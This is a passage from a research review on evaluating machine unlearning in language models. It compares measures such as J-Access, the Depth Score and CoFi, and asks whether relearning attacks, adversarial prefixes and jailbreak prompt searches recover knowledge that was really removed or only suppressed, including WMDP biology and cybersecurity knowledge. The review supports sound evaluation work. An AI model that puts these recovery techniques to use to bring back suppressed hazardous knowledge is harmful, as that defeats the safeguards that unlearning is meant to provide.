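*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest outside check on the Depth Score. It examines 398 of the unlearned TOFU models that Dorna and colleagues had released. Its measure, J-Access, uses questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. J-Access multiplies each middle-layer activation by a matrix that estimates how the later layers would transform it, converts the result into token scores, and checks whether any part of the name is among the top ten tokens. The matrix is there to avoid the Logit Lens assumption that all layers represent information alike.

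J-Access is 0 for a model at the retain model's level and 1 for a model at the original model's level. The median over the 398 models was 0.69, and 85 per cent were above the retain model's level. J-Access had a correlation of −0.72 with the Depth Score, which is in the expected direction because J-Access rises with remaining knowledge and the Depth Score falls. This supports the Depth Score with a quite different technique, though on the same benchmark.

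The agreement is weaker for rankings of unlearning methods. For each method, the table shows the Depth Score of the configuration that Lee, Kim and Jo selected and the median J-Access that Song and colleagues found over all configurations.

| Method | Depth Score (higher: more erased) | Median J-Access (lower: more erased) |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL (imitates the original with the true answer's score lowered) | 0.871 | 0.88 |
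| AltPO | 0.816 | 0.75 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 | 0.62 |
| Preference for a refusal | 0.686 | 0.59 |
| RMU | 0.667 | 0.88 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.515 | 0.62 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.251 | 1.00 |

Training on "I don't know" ranks last on both Depth Score and J-Access, but the two rankings overall are practically uncorrelated. UNDIAL has the highest Depth Score and one of the worst J-Access values, while NPO ranks first on J-Access and near the bottom on Depth Score. This does not refute either measure, because a selected configuration can differ greatly from a method's median, but developers should not choose a method from one internal score.

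Internal measures can also fail when a developer trains a model to do well on them. Song and colleagues added a penalty for high J-Access to the unlearning objective. J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of held-out answers that came back after relearning rose from 28 to 39 per cent. The Depth Score hardly changed (0.75 to 0.76), so concealing the knowledge did not improve the score, but the score also did not reflect that the model had become easier to attack.

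*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) patches in the opposite direction, from the original model into the unlearned one. This tests whether the unlearned model's later layers can still use the missing information, whereas the Depth Score tests whether its activations still supply it. Three of the five researchers also developed the Depth Score, so the study is not an independent replication. It also uses image classifiers instead of language models.

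They made a classifier forget one class, such as birds, and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, to find the features specific to that class. They then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original:

$$\hat h=h_{\text{unl}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}}-h_{\text{unl}}).$$

On the CIFAR-10 images, this raised accuracy on birds above 80 per cent in at least one layer for eight of the twelve methods. One of the eight was retraining without birds, for which accuracy on birds rose from 0 to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent, depending on the layer. Jang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, since the retrained model started from a network already trained on a very large collection of images.

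The strength of the intervention may also contribute. With $\alpha=1$, the features would match the original model's, but Jang, Lee and colleagues used $\alpha=10$, which moves them ten times as far. The added signal comes from the original model's response to the image, so it may partly supply the answer. Testing the intervention on a classifier that had never seen a bird, even in pretraining, would show how much accuracy the intervention can create by itself.

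## Does knowledge that returns after an attack prove it was never removed?

Jang, Lee and colleagues' retrained classifier could have gained its accuracy on birds from pretraining or from the intervention itself, and every other recovery in this field raises the same doubt. Researchers who treat recovery as proof of retention reason that if an unlearned model fails a question and then answers it after an attack, it must have held the answer all along. That reasoning is weak where it assumes that the attack did not supply the answer.

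How much a recovery proves depends on how often the same attack would succeed in each case:

$$\text{strength of evidence}=\frac{\Pr(\text{recovery}\mid\text{knowledge retained})}{\Pr(\text{recovery}\mid\text{knowledge removed})}.$$

If an attack succeeds on 90 per cent of models that hide the knowledge and 10 per cent of models that have lost it, a success is nine times as likely when the knowledge is hidden, and a failure is nine times as likely when it is gone. A weaker attack might succeed on 20 and 2 per cent. Its successes would be slightly stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, with a ratio of ten, but its failures would be almost no evidence of removal, because it fails on 80 per cent of models that hide the knowledge and 98 per cent of models that have lost it. An attack that teaches the answers succeeds more often on models that have lost the knowledge, which pushes the ratio for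 successes towards 1 and makes them weaker evidence that the knowledge was hidden.

### How an attack can supply the answers

Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of TOFU's 200 invented authors, to test whether fine-tuning can supply the answers. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU, so its training data could not have contained the answers. Fine-tuning it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on questions it had not been trained on.

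Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations within TOFU. For example, a surname such as Al-Kuwaiti can hint at a birthplace, and training on other authors could teach a model to use such hints. There may be a simpler explanation if Feng and colleagues divided the data by question rather than by author. A random 500 of the 2,000 questions would include at least one about roughly 94 per cent of the authors, and knowing an author's birthplace helps a model answer a question about their native language. Either way, a model can improve at TOFU questions without having held the tested facts beforehand.

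Prompts can carry information too. Łucki and colleagues had used a program called Enhanced GCG to find 100 tokens that, placed before any WMDP biology question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues estimate that giving the right letter for 55 per cent of 1,300 questions takes

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times0.55\approx1430\text{ bits},$$

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The prefix is therefore long enough to contain the answers. In theory it needs even less room, since guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, and raising accuracy from 25 to 55 per cent takes only about 380 bits.

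But the argument depends on where the answers came from as well as on the prefix's capacity. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose correct letters amount to at most 20 bits. Any other information in the prefix came from the models the search used. If it came from the unlearned model, that model still had the knowledge. But the search also tried to match the original model's activations, and information from those activations would be new to the unlearned model.

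Feng and colleagues tested whether an attack can inject knowledge by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then optimising a prefix on that model with seven questions. Putting the prefix before the test questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They take this as a sign that the prefix injected knowledge, but it could also have helped a small model use what it already knew, since 39.9 per cent is well above guessing. Repeating the experiment with a model overfitted to wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations. Accuracy should then fall if the prefix carries answers, but still rise if it only makes the model better at multiple choice.

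### How the answer format changes the result

Feng and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring a multiple-choice question after an attack. One takes the most probable letter, as WMDP does, and the other ignores the letters and takes the option whose full text has the highest average log-probability per token. After fine-tuning attacks on models unlearned with RMU and NPO, accuracy by letter returned to about the original model's level, but accuracy by text did not, particularly for NPO. With the Enhanced GCG prefix, accuracy was 53.9 per cent by letter and 26.3 per cent when the model had to write its answer.

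They found further disagreement with the adversarial compression ratio, which compares the length of a text $y$ with that of the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model produce it:

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}.$$

Feng and colleagues searched for short prompts that would make Zephyr-7B give the correct answers to 100 questions from each WMDP subject, before and after unlearning. RMU and NPO slightly reduced the share of successful searches when the correct letter only had to rank above the other three, and greatly reduced it when the letter had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write the correct answer in full, RMU reduced the share but NPO raised it above the original model's. Yet on the biology questions, the median ratio of answer length to prompt length, in tokens, fell from 2.50 to 1.58 after NPO and to 1.25 after RMU. NPO thus made more of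 the answers reachable, but with longer prompts.

Feng and colleagues conclude from these results that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways in which people will use the model. They recommend that evaluators state how much information an attack may inject and report leakage in several answer formats. They also recommend treating a memorisation test such as ACR as strong evidence that the model holds a long text if a short prompt draws it out, but as inconclusive if no such prompt is found. A positive result is weaker evidence when the text is only slightly longer than the prompt. An arbitrary token can carry about 15 bits, far more than a typical token of ordinary prose, so the prompt itself could encode much of the answer.

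Like the prefix estimate, a stated budget in bits limits how much information an attack could inject but doesn't measure how much it did inject. Feng and colleagues used a few unlearning methods and academic benchmarks, and they present their experiments as proof that the flaws exist. They do not estimate how many published recoveries the flaws explain, which would require a control for each attack.

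### Relearning by a model that never had the facts

The most direct control is to apply the same attack to a retain model, as Dorna and colleagues do in their relearning formula. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports three relearning attacks on TOFU, each lasting one pass over the retain set, the forget set or both. The table shows ES for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over TOFU's three forget-set sizes.

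| Model | Before the attack | Retain set | Forget set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| GradDiff | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

One pass over the forget set raised ES by 0.017 for the retain model and by 0.315 for the RMU model. If the RMU model were learning the material from scratch at the retain model's rate, that would account for about a twentieth of its increase.

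The retain-set column is even stronger evidence, and it answers the objection about spurious correlations, at least for ES. The retain model has already learned whatever can be learned about the forgotten authors from the others, yet its ES is only 0.064. The RMU model reached 0.412 after training on those other authors. Since ES counts exact continuations, much of the forgotten wording must still have been in the RMU model. Multiple-choice accuracy would need the same comparison, with the retain model's accuracy as the zero point instead of 25 per cent.

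The model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered more forgotten knowledge after training on the retain set than on the forget set, which would be hard to explain if the attack worked only by teaching answers. Unlearning had reduced the model's general usefulness score to 0.199. Training on the retain set raised it to 0.598, while training on the forget set raised it only to 0.359. The model probably had to regain its fluency before it could write out the knowledge it still stored.

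Faster relearning on the forget set itself is harder to interpret. The unlearned model might still contain the answers, or it might keep only something that makes them easier to learn, such as the authors' names or the usual phrasing. The control also fails if the attack is strong enough to bring both models to a perfect score. It works here because a single pass taught the retain model so little.

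Researchers have used the same comparison outside text generation. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that models unlearned with two methods, SSD and POUR-D, regained 90 per cent accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than retrained models did when trained on five forgotten examples. Models unlearned with a third method, SCRUB, recovered within four or five passes but were left with no accuracy on the retained material, so recovery speed alone was a poor guide. For image generators, *UNO* (2025) compares how much each unlearned model recovers with how much a model retrained from scratch does. On a set of celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one, though the results differed sharply between datasets and each came from a single run.

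### Training data that lacks the answers

Where no retain model exists, an evaluator can instead choose training data that does not contain the answers to the test questions, as Hu and colleagues did with related text. Feng and colleagues also prefer attacks that use the retain set, because recovery is then better evidence about the unlearning. They cite a result from Łucki and colleagues in which training an RMU model on five retain-set examples, too few to contain the answers to the nearly 1,300 test questions, raised its accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent. The original model scored 64.4 per cent.

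*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on WMDP's biology material restored forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity, and that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity material restored biology. Papers about viruses are unlikely to contain facts about software exploits, so the restored knowledge was presumably still in the model before the fine-tuning.

It is hard to choose retraining data that is close enough to the unlearned material to undo the suppression but too distant to teach the answers. An evaluator who retrained an RMU model only on Fan, Wang and colleagues' arithmetic problems would have seen no sign that the knowledge could return. Format also matters. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model with multiple-choice questions and another with ordinary documents, then retrained each on both kinds of text. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format was the same as in unlearning.

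### Testing on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that allows training on real forget-set facts without teaching the answers being tested. They divide the facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, and unlearn both. The attacker then retrains the model on $T$ and tests it on $V$. Retraining on $T$ may lift the suppression from $V$, because the same unlearning run suppressed both groups. It should not teach $V$ if the facts are independent, meaning that none can be worked out from the others.

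Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had instead dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost the fact should have ended up with weights that did not predictably differ. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning process, the requirement is

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. High accuracy on $V$ after the attack shows that the requirement fails. Accuracy near chance only makes it plausible that the requirement holds.

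Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Three of their four datasets contained knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a reduced version of WMDP. To make the WMDP questions independent of one another, they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a shared skill, which cut the set from about 3,260 questions to 785. Each dataset had 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the result would not depend on one wording.

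They measured the outcome as

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate exceeded 88 per cent with every method that reduced the model's accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5 per cent. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it does not subtract correct guesses. If the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean that the unlearned model scored 61.6 per cent. Guessing alone would score 25 per cent, and after subtracting that from both scores, the unlearned model would have 81 per cent of the original's knowledge. A model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36 per cent.

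The fourth dataset paired invented names with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35 per cent, about what guessing could produce. This dataset also had the best control, a model that had never learned the birth years. After training on $T$, it reached at most 31.2 per cent on $V$, slightly above chance, and choosing the best of several learning rates and training lengths could explain the excess. The other three datasets had no such control, so the argument there depends on how carefully Deeb and Roger separated the facts in $T$ from those in $V$.

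The result depends heavily on that separation. An earlier version of the birthday data mistakenly listed a few names twice with different years, and the attack did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the gradient difference and wrong-answer unlearning methods.

Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make fine-tuned facts easier to remove. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, whose facts all come from fine-tuning, make unlearning look more durable than it would be on hazardous knowledge from pretraining. One dataset is thin support for a general claim, and the unlearning method RMU did not follow the pattern.

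### Comparing methods from the same starting point

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same division into $T$ and $V$ to compare newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. A layer's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along thousands of others, the minor components. Existing methods mostly changed the dominant components. Retraining on $T$ reversed those changes, often by more than 90 per cent, but reversed changes to the minor components much less. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones.

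MCU was tested as an addition to other methods. The table shows what it added to the strongest of these, which combines MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking drives the outputs of certain blocks in the network away from their original values, and CIR filters common directions out of the weight updates. Accuracy in the table is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option.

| Comparison | Method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining on $T$ (%) | Gap |
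|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, main results | Without MCU | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| | With MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| Cybersecurity, matched | Without MCU | 23.6 | 38.9 | 15.3 |
| | With MCU | 23.9 | 32.6 | 8.7 |
| Biology, main results | Without MCU | 22.1 | 29.7 | 7.6 |
| | With MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 |
| Biology, matched | Without MCU | 23.2 | 29.6 | 6.5 |
| | With MCU | 22.8 | 25.4 | 2.5 |

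In the main cybersecurity results, MCU reduces the gap between starting and final accuracy by 11.3 points, but it lowers final accuracy by only 5.6. About half of the reduction therefore comes from a higher starting accuracy. The model without MCU started at 20.2 per cent, which is below chance, so it could gain nearly five points just by rising to the level of random guessing.

A smaller gap between accuracy before and after an attack can look like better resistance even when the model answers more questions correctly after the attack. On the biology questions, adding SAM to MLP Breaking and CIR reduced the gap from 7.6 to 5.5 percentage points, but accuracy after the attack rose from 29.7 to 31.4 per cent. The gap shrank only because accuracy after unlearning, before the attack, rose by more, from 22.1 to 25.9 per cent.

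To remove this problem, Xiao and colleagues saved each model after every pass of unlearning, attacked all the saved versions, and compared pairs with nearly the same accuracy before the attack and about the same general language ability. MCU's advantage after the attack was then 6.3 points in cybersecurity and 4.2 in biology. These differences are modest given the size of the test. The cybersecurity dataset has 203 questions and the biology dataset has 144, but only a fifth of each is in $V$, so the biology result depends on about 29 questions. MCU was also not always the best addition. In cybersecurity, the version with SAM ended at 28.5 per cent, lower than MCU's 31.6, though with slightly more damage to general language ability.

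### When nothing comes back

Xiao and colleagues' own theory offers a reason not to read low recovery as removal. They derive an approximate formula for how much of the change along component $k$ an attacker reverses in $n$ training steps:

$$\text{Share reversed}\approx1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. If an attack reverses 90 per cent of the change along one component, it reverses only about 2 per cent along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The formula describes slow recovery, and slow recovery is compatible with knowledge that is still there. Xiao and colleagues add that training on related text gives no consistent signal along the minor components, so more steps might not help. They also tried an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations on $T$. With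 MCU, this brought accuracy to 28.7 per cent in cybersecurity and 28.0 in biology. They call this attacker strictly stronger, but in cybersecurity it recovered less than ordinary retraining had, so its failure adds little.

A model that appears to resist one attack can fail almost completely under another. In Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' experiments on the larger Llama-3.2-3B, training on the retain set alone raised RMU's ES from 0.054 to 0.123, and training on the forget set alone raised it to 0.139. Training on both raised it to 0.755, while the retain model reached only 0.082. Similarly, Deeb and Roger overcame Representation Noising, a method designed to block harmful fine-tuning, after searching extensively over learning rates and training lengths.

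Recovery can also be low because unlearning has damaged the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues deleted the largest 3 per cent of the weights in part of the network. ES was 0.033 both before and after relearning, which would be perfect resistance if the model's general usefulness had not dropped to zero. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* likewise reports that collapsed models recover little under relearning.

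A score may also fail to rise after an attack because unlearning barely lowered it. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent. Relearning then lowered it by another 2.7 points. Judged only by the change under attack, adding noise looks more robust than their own unlearning method, which lost 1.2 points under the same attack.

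The best check on a failed attack is to run it on a model known to hide the facts. Deeb and Roger made one by teaching birth years to Llama with the second half of its layers frozen. They then froze the first half, where the facts were, and ran unlearning on the second. They also trained the model to keep other people's birth years, so that it could not just suppress all birth years. Accuracy on the forgotten years fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on $T$ brought it back to 83, so the attack can find facts hidden in this way. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it might miss them if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, because lifting the suppression from one fact would then not lift it from the others.

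### Conclusions that each result permits

In the table, an "ignorant model" is one that never learned the facts, such as a retain model, and a "hiding model" is one that is known to contain them but does not express them.

| Attack outcome | Control outcome | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Score recovers | No control | The attack works in practice. The knowledge may have come from the model or from the attack. |
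| Score recovers | An ignorant model reaches the same score | The attack can supply the answers. The result is no evidence of retention, or of removal. |
| Score recovers after training on the forgotten facts themselves | An ignorant model gains much less | The model kept something that helps it relearn, though not necessarily the facts. |
| Score recovers on facts absent from the training data | An ignorant model stays near chance | The model retained at least some of the tested facts. |
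| Score recovers by letter but not in written answers | An ignorant model stays near chance by letter | The model can still recognise some answers. Whether it can produce them is open. |
| Score stays low | The attack also fails on a hiding model | The attack is too weak to support a conclusion. |
| Score stays low | General ability has collapsed | Damage may explain the result. It is no evidence of selective removal. |
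| Score stays low | The attack succeeds on a hiding model, and general ability is intact | Removal is more likely, but the model may hide the facts in a way that the attack cannot reach. |
| Score barely changes | It was already near the original model's level | Unlearning removed little or nothing that the score can detect. |

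## Can a score taken before an attack predict what the attack recovers?

Attacking a model with proper controls takes time, and a developer may have dozens of candidate models. A score that identified in advance which models would reveal forgotten knowledge under attack would save much of that work. Such a score would have to predict the knowledge that an attack recovers, as well as being stable. Stability, which Wang and colleagues' correlation test examines, is the relation between a model's scores before and after an attack.

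A score can stay the same under attack without predicting how much the attack recovers. Suppose four models score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16 both before and after an attack, and the attack recovers 60, 10, 10 and 60 per cent of the forgotten answers. The correlation between score and recovery is zero. Conversely, a score that rises steeply under attack may still have correctly ranked the models beforehand by how much the attack would recover.

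### Similar scores, different leaks

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, checked whether the usual scores predict how often an automated search for jailbreak prompts recovers the answers to forget-set questions. On WMDP biology, models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had similar accuracy, at 27 and 25 per cent, and regained it along similar curves when fine-tuned on forgotten data. Yet the search succeeded on 60 per cent of questions with NPO and 33 per cent with SimNPO. On TOFU's largest forget set the order was reversed, with 36.25 per cent for NPO and 60 per cent for SimNPO. Rybak and colleagues conclude that neither standard scores nor relearning behaviour reliably ranks methods by what prompts can recover.

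The WMDP result comes from 100 questions and the TOFU result from 400. If the questions are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the gap is roughly 14 to 40 points on WMDP and 17 to 30 on TOFU. The TOFU interval is too narrow, because the 400 questions concern only 20 authors. Even so, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain either gap. There is more uncertainty about the training, because each method was used to train only one model per benchmark, and a different learning rate or random seed might have changed the order of the methods.

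Two pairs of models are also a small part of the published results. The table lists the standard scores beside the attack success rates, with the scores converted so that higher means more knowledge.

| Method | WMDP accuracy (%) | WMDP attack (%) | TOFU ROUGE-L | TOFU probability | TOFU extraction score | TOFU attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on "I don't know" | 34 | 93 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 22 |
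| UNDIAL | 35 | 85 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 | not reported |
| Preference for a refusal | 33 | 69 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 22 |
| NPO | 27 | 60 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 36.25 |
| SimNPO | 25 | 33 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 60 |
| GradDiff | 27 | 31 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 8.25 |
| AltPO | not reported | not reported | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 30 |

On WMDP, ranking the six methods by ordinary accuracy before the attack gives a similar order to ranking them by how much the attack recovers, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84. The three methods with the highest accuracy were also the three that leaked most. Accuracy does not separate NPO from SimNPO, but a developer could still have used it to avoid the worst models.

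On TOFU, Rybak and colleagues describe the standard scores of NPO and SimNPO as broadly similar. That is fair for ROUGE-L and the extraction score (probably Extraction Strength, since the paper cites the same source for it), but the probability scores are 0.29 for NPO and 0.06 for SimNPO. SimNPO leaked more than NPO, even though all three scores indicated that it had forgotten more.

Across the five TOFU methods with both scores and attack results, the rank correlation with attack success is 0.87 for ROUGE-L, 0.10 for the extraction score (ES) and −0.10 for probability. This nearly reverses the order in the stability tests, where ES did best and ROUGE-L did badly. With only five methods, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. ROUGE-L might also do well here because, like the attack's success, it depends on what the model writes.

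How well a score predicts recovery depends on the attack, as the model trained on "I don't know" replies shows. It has by far the highest probability and extraction scores, so much of the wording must still be in its weights, but the prompt search succeeded on only 22 per cent of questions. ROUGE-L predicted that result better, though the probability and extraction scores probably better reflected what the model still held. Those two scores might have been better predictors of what a relearning attack would recover.

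Rybak and colleagues also lack a retain model, so some successes may come from the thousands of attempts the search can make per question. Damage to the model could also hide knowledge from the search. In two of their WMDP examples, on unrelated subjects, the SimNPO model gave option B 85 and 82 per cent of the probability before the attack and divided the rest among the other options in almost the same way. A model whose choice hardly depends on the question may resist a prompt search for that reason alone.

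### Measuring change on target and general text

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for warning signs in the weights. Their measure, Concept Fisher (CoFi), builds on Fisher information, the average squared gradient for each weight. Computing it on a collection of texts $C$ for all the measured weights gives a vector $\hat F$. The CoFi shift is the relative change in this vector between the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

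$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C)=\frac{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times100\%.$$

The evaluator computes the shift on three collections: the forget set ($C_F$), related material that the model should keep ($C_A$), and general text from Wikipedia ($C_G$). The comparison between target and general content is the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\Delta\text{CoFi}(C_G)}{\max\left(\Delta\text{CoFi}(C_F),\,\Delta\text{CoFi}(C_A)\right)}.$$

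Ataee and Triantafillou call an update a no-op if all three shifts are below 1.5 per cent, and globally destructive if $\rho$ is at least 0.75 and the shift on general text exceeds 1 per cent. They chose 0.75 after seeing the results, because no model had a $\rho$ between 0.66 and 0.85. They call the remaining updates partially localized if the shift is larger on the forget set than on the related material, and collateral dominant otherwise. On Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, $\rho$ is 0.03 for RMU and 2.2 for gradient ascent.

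Ataee and Triantafillou note that a large shift could equally reflect lost knowledge, suppressed knowledge, or a change in how the model expresses what it knows.

### Recovery and what was lost

To relate CoFi to recovery, researchers fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B for five passes over 50 forget-set documents. They measured recovery as the rise in WMDP accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The Spearman correlation between recovery and the CoFi shift on the forget set was 0.65. Without the three globally destructive models, the Pearson correlation was 0.76.

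| Unlearned model | CoFi shift, forget set (%) | CoFi shift, general text (%) | General accuracy (%) | WMDP accuracy, before → after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three no-op models | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 66 | 57 → 57 |
| RMU | 7.1 | 0.2 | 65 | 29 → 57 |
| Adaptive-RMU (a variant of RMU) | 6.4 | 0.5 | 61 | 26 → 56 |
| NPO | 6.1 | 1.9 | 63 | 40 → 56 |
| SimNPO | 6.6 | 2.2 | 61 | 39 → 56 |
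| DPO | 7.6 | 0.2 | 64 | 52 → 58 |
| LoKU+FILA (starts from weights chosen by Fisher information) | 14.2 | 12.2 | 25 | 23 → 25 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2 | 15.3 | 27 | 26 → 26 |
| GradDiff | 2.8 | 11.4 | 24 | 26 → 26 |

The last three rows show how general damage can look like resistance to attack. Relearning recovered nothing from the gradient-ascent model, so a ranking by recovery would put it near the top. But its accuracy on general questions had already fallen from 66 to 27 per cent, barely above guessing, and the short fine-tuning run did not restore it. The large CoFi shift on general text reveals this collapse, but an ordinary test of general knowledge does too, with much less work.

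Collapse does not reliably protect a model from relearning. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent again damaged the whole model, reducing general accuracy to 26 per cent, but the same relearning attack restored 16.5 points of WMDP accuracy, more than half of what the model had lost.

The correlations among the other eight models are weak evidence because there are so few models. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the Pearson correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.95. Even that interval assumes the data don't cluster, but these fall into two groups: three models that hardly changed and had nothing to recover, and five that changed and recovered something. Among those five, the correlation is about −0.4, since DPO had the largest shift and the smallest recovery. CoFi could hardly have ranked the five anyway, because their shifts range only from 6.1 to 7.6 per cent and NPO's estimate alone has a margin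 of error of 1.5 points either way.

A deeper problem is that recovery was measured as the gain in accuracy during the attack. All eight of these models ended between 56 and 58 per cent, close to the original model's 57, so each regained almost exactly the accuracy that unlearning had removed. The correlation between the accuracy lost and regained is above 0.99. A developer could have forecast recovery from the ordinary WMDP score, without computing any gradients. Xiao and colleagues had warned that such gains are hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies. Accuracy after the attack would be a better outcome to predict, but this attack brought every working model back to the same level, leaving no differences to predict.

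Results on Qwen3-32B are similar. Six methods changed the model enough to count as collateral dominant, but none had lowered its WMDP accuracy, and relearning raised that accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Adaptive-RMU counted as a no-op, but it had lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and relearning raised it by 6, the largest gain of any method. Ataee and Triantafillou propose CoFi only as a way to choose which models need further tests, and they say that a large shift does not certify durable removal.

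### Predicting speed

Song and colleagues tested prediction most directly. They measured J-Access, their internal score for whether a forgotten author's name is still accessible, then ran relearning attacks. J-Access had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 with the amount recovered and −0.70 with the number of fine-tuning steps needed for recovery, so models with more accessible names tended to recover sooner.

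One possible reason for the difference is the ceiling in Ataee and Triantafillou's results. Once an attack has restored nearly everything in most models, the amounts recovered differ little, but the speeds of recovery can still differ a great deal. Speed matters to a defender because it determines how much data and computation an attacker needs.

Song and colleagues also found a positive correlation between J-Access and recovery within each of the eight unlearning methods, so the correlation does not come only from differences between methods. Lighter unlearning with the same method could still produce both a higher J-Access and an easier recovery. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation remained positive among models that had passed the behavioural tests. The score ranks whole models, and Song and colleagues say that it cannot certify the deletion of any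 single item, so a person who had asked for one record to be removed could not rely on it to confirm the deletion.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues call the same task attack-free prediction. The aim is to estimate how well an unlearned model will withstand relearning, given the original model, the unlearned model and the two data sets. Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, depends on where the weights changed. They argue that the overall distance between the two models' weights can overstate robustness if large changes fall on weights that the retained knowledge needs, and understate it if small changes fall on exactly the weights that matter for the forgotten material.

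### Can evaluators skip the attacks?

Lee, Kim and Jo make the strongest claim of these researchers. Their activation-patching measure, the Depth Score, hardly changed under quantization and relearning, so they call the score taken beforehand "a strong predictor of robust knowledge erasure". If they are right, evaluators could skip retesting each model after every perturbation. That would save a developer considerable testing when comparing 150 models, as Lee, Kim and Jo did.

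Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that there is little point in recomputing the Depth Score if it barely changes when the weights are rounded to 4 bits or fine-tuned for one pass. A stable score doesn't show whether the model has begun to answer forgotten questions, and they report no correlation between the earlier score and the knowledge later recovered.

The paper's explanation for the score's stability makes this gap more serious. It says that one pass of fine-tuning quickly restores a model's ability to generate the answers but has little effect on the deeper knowledge that the score measures. If a model had a low Depth Score before the attack, the score had correctly indicated that the knowledge was still there. But a model with a high score could start producing the answers again while its score stayed the same. This second case is the relevant one, because the robustness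 test includes only models that the Depth Score had classed as erased. ROUGE's rapid recovery doesn't show how often this happened, since ROUGE was tested on models that had passed its own filter.

Indirect evidence doesn't settle whether the Depth Score predicts recovery. The Depth Score correlates with J-Access at −0.72, and J-Access correlates with recovery at 0.35. Even if both figures came from the same models, the correlation between the Depth Score and recovery could be anywhere from −0.90, which would make the score an excellent predictor, to 0.40, which would mean that models rated as more thoroughly erased tended to leak more. In one unfavourable case, Song and colleagues' training against J-Access increased recovery after relearning but hardly changed the Depth Score.

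The robustness results also cover a narrow range of attacks. They come from 1B models on TOFU, with one kind of rounding and one fine-tuning recipe. An attacker can also train for longer, use other data or search for prompts. Rybak and colleagues' NPO and SimNPO models relearned at similar rates but leaked very differently in response to prompts. Lee, Kim and Jo themselves advise against treating the score as an absolute guarantee and recommend using it within a wider set of safety checks.

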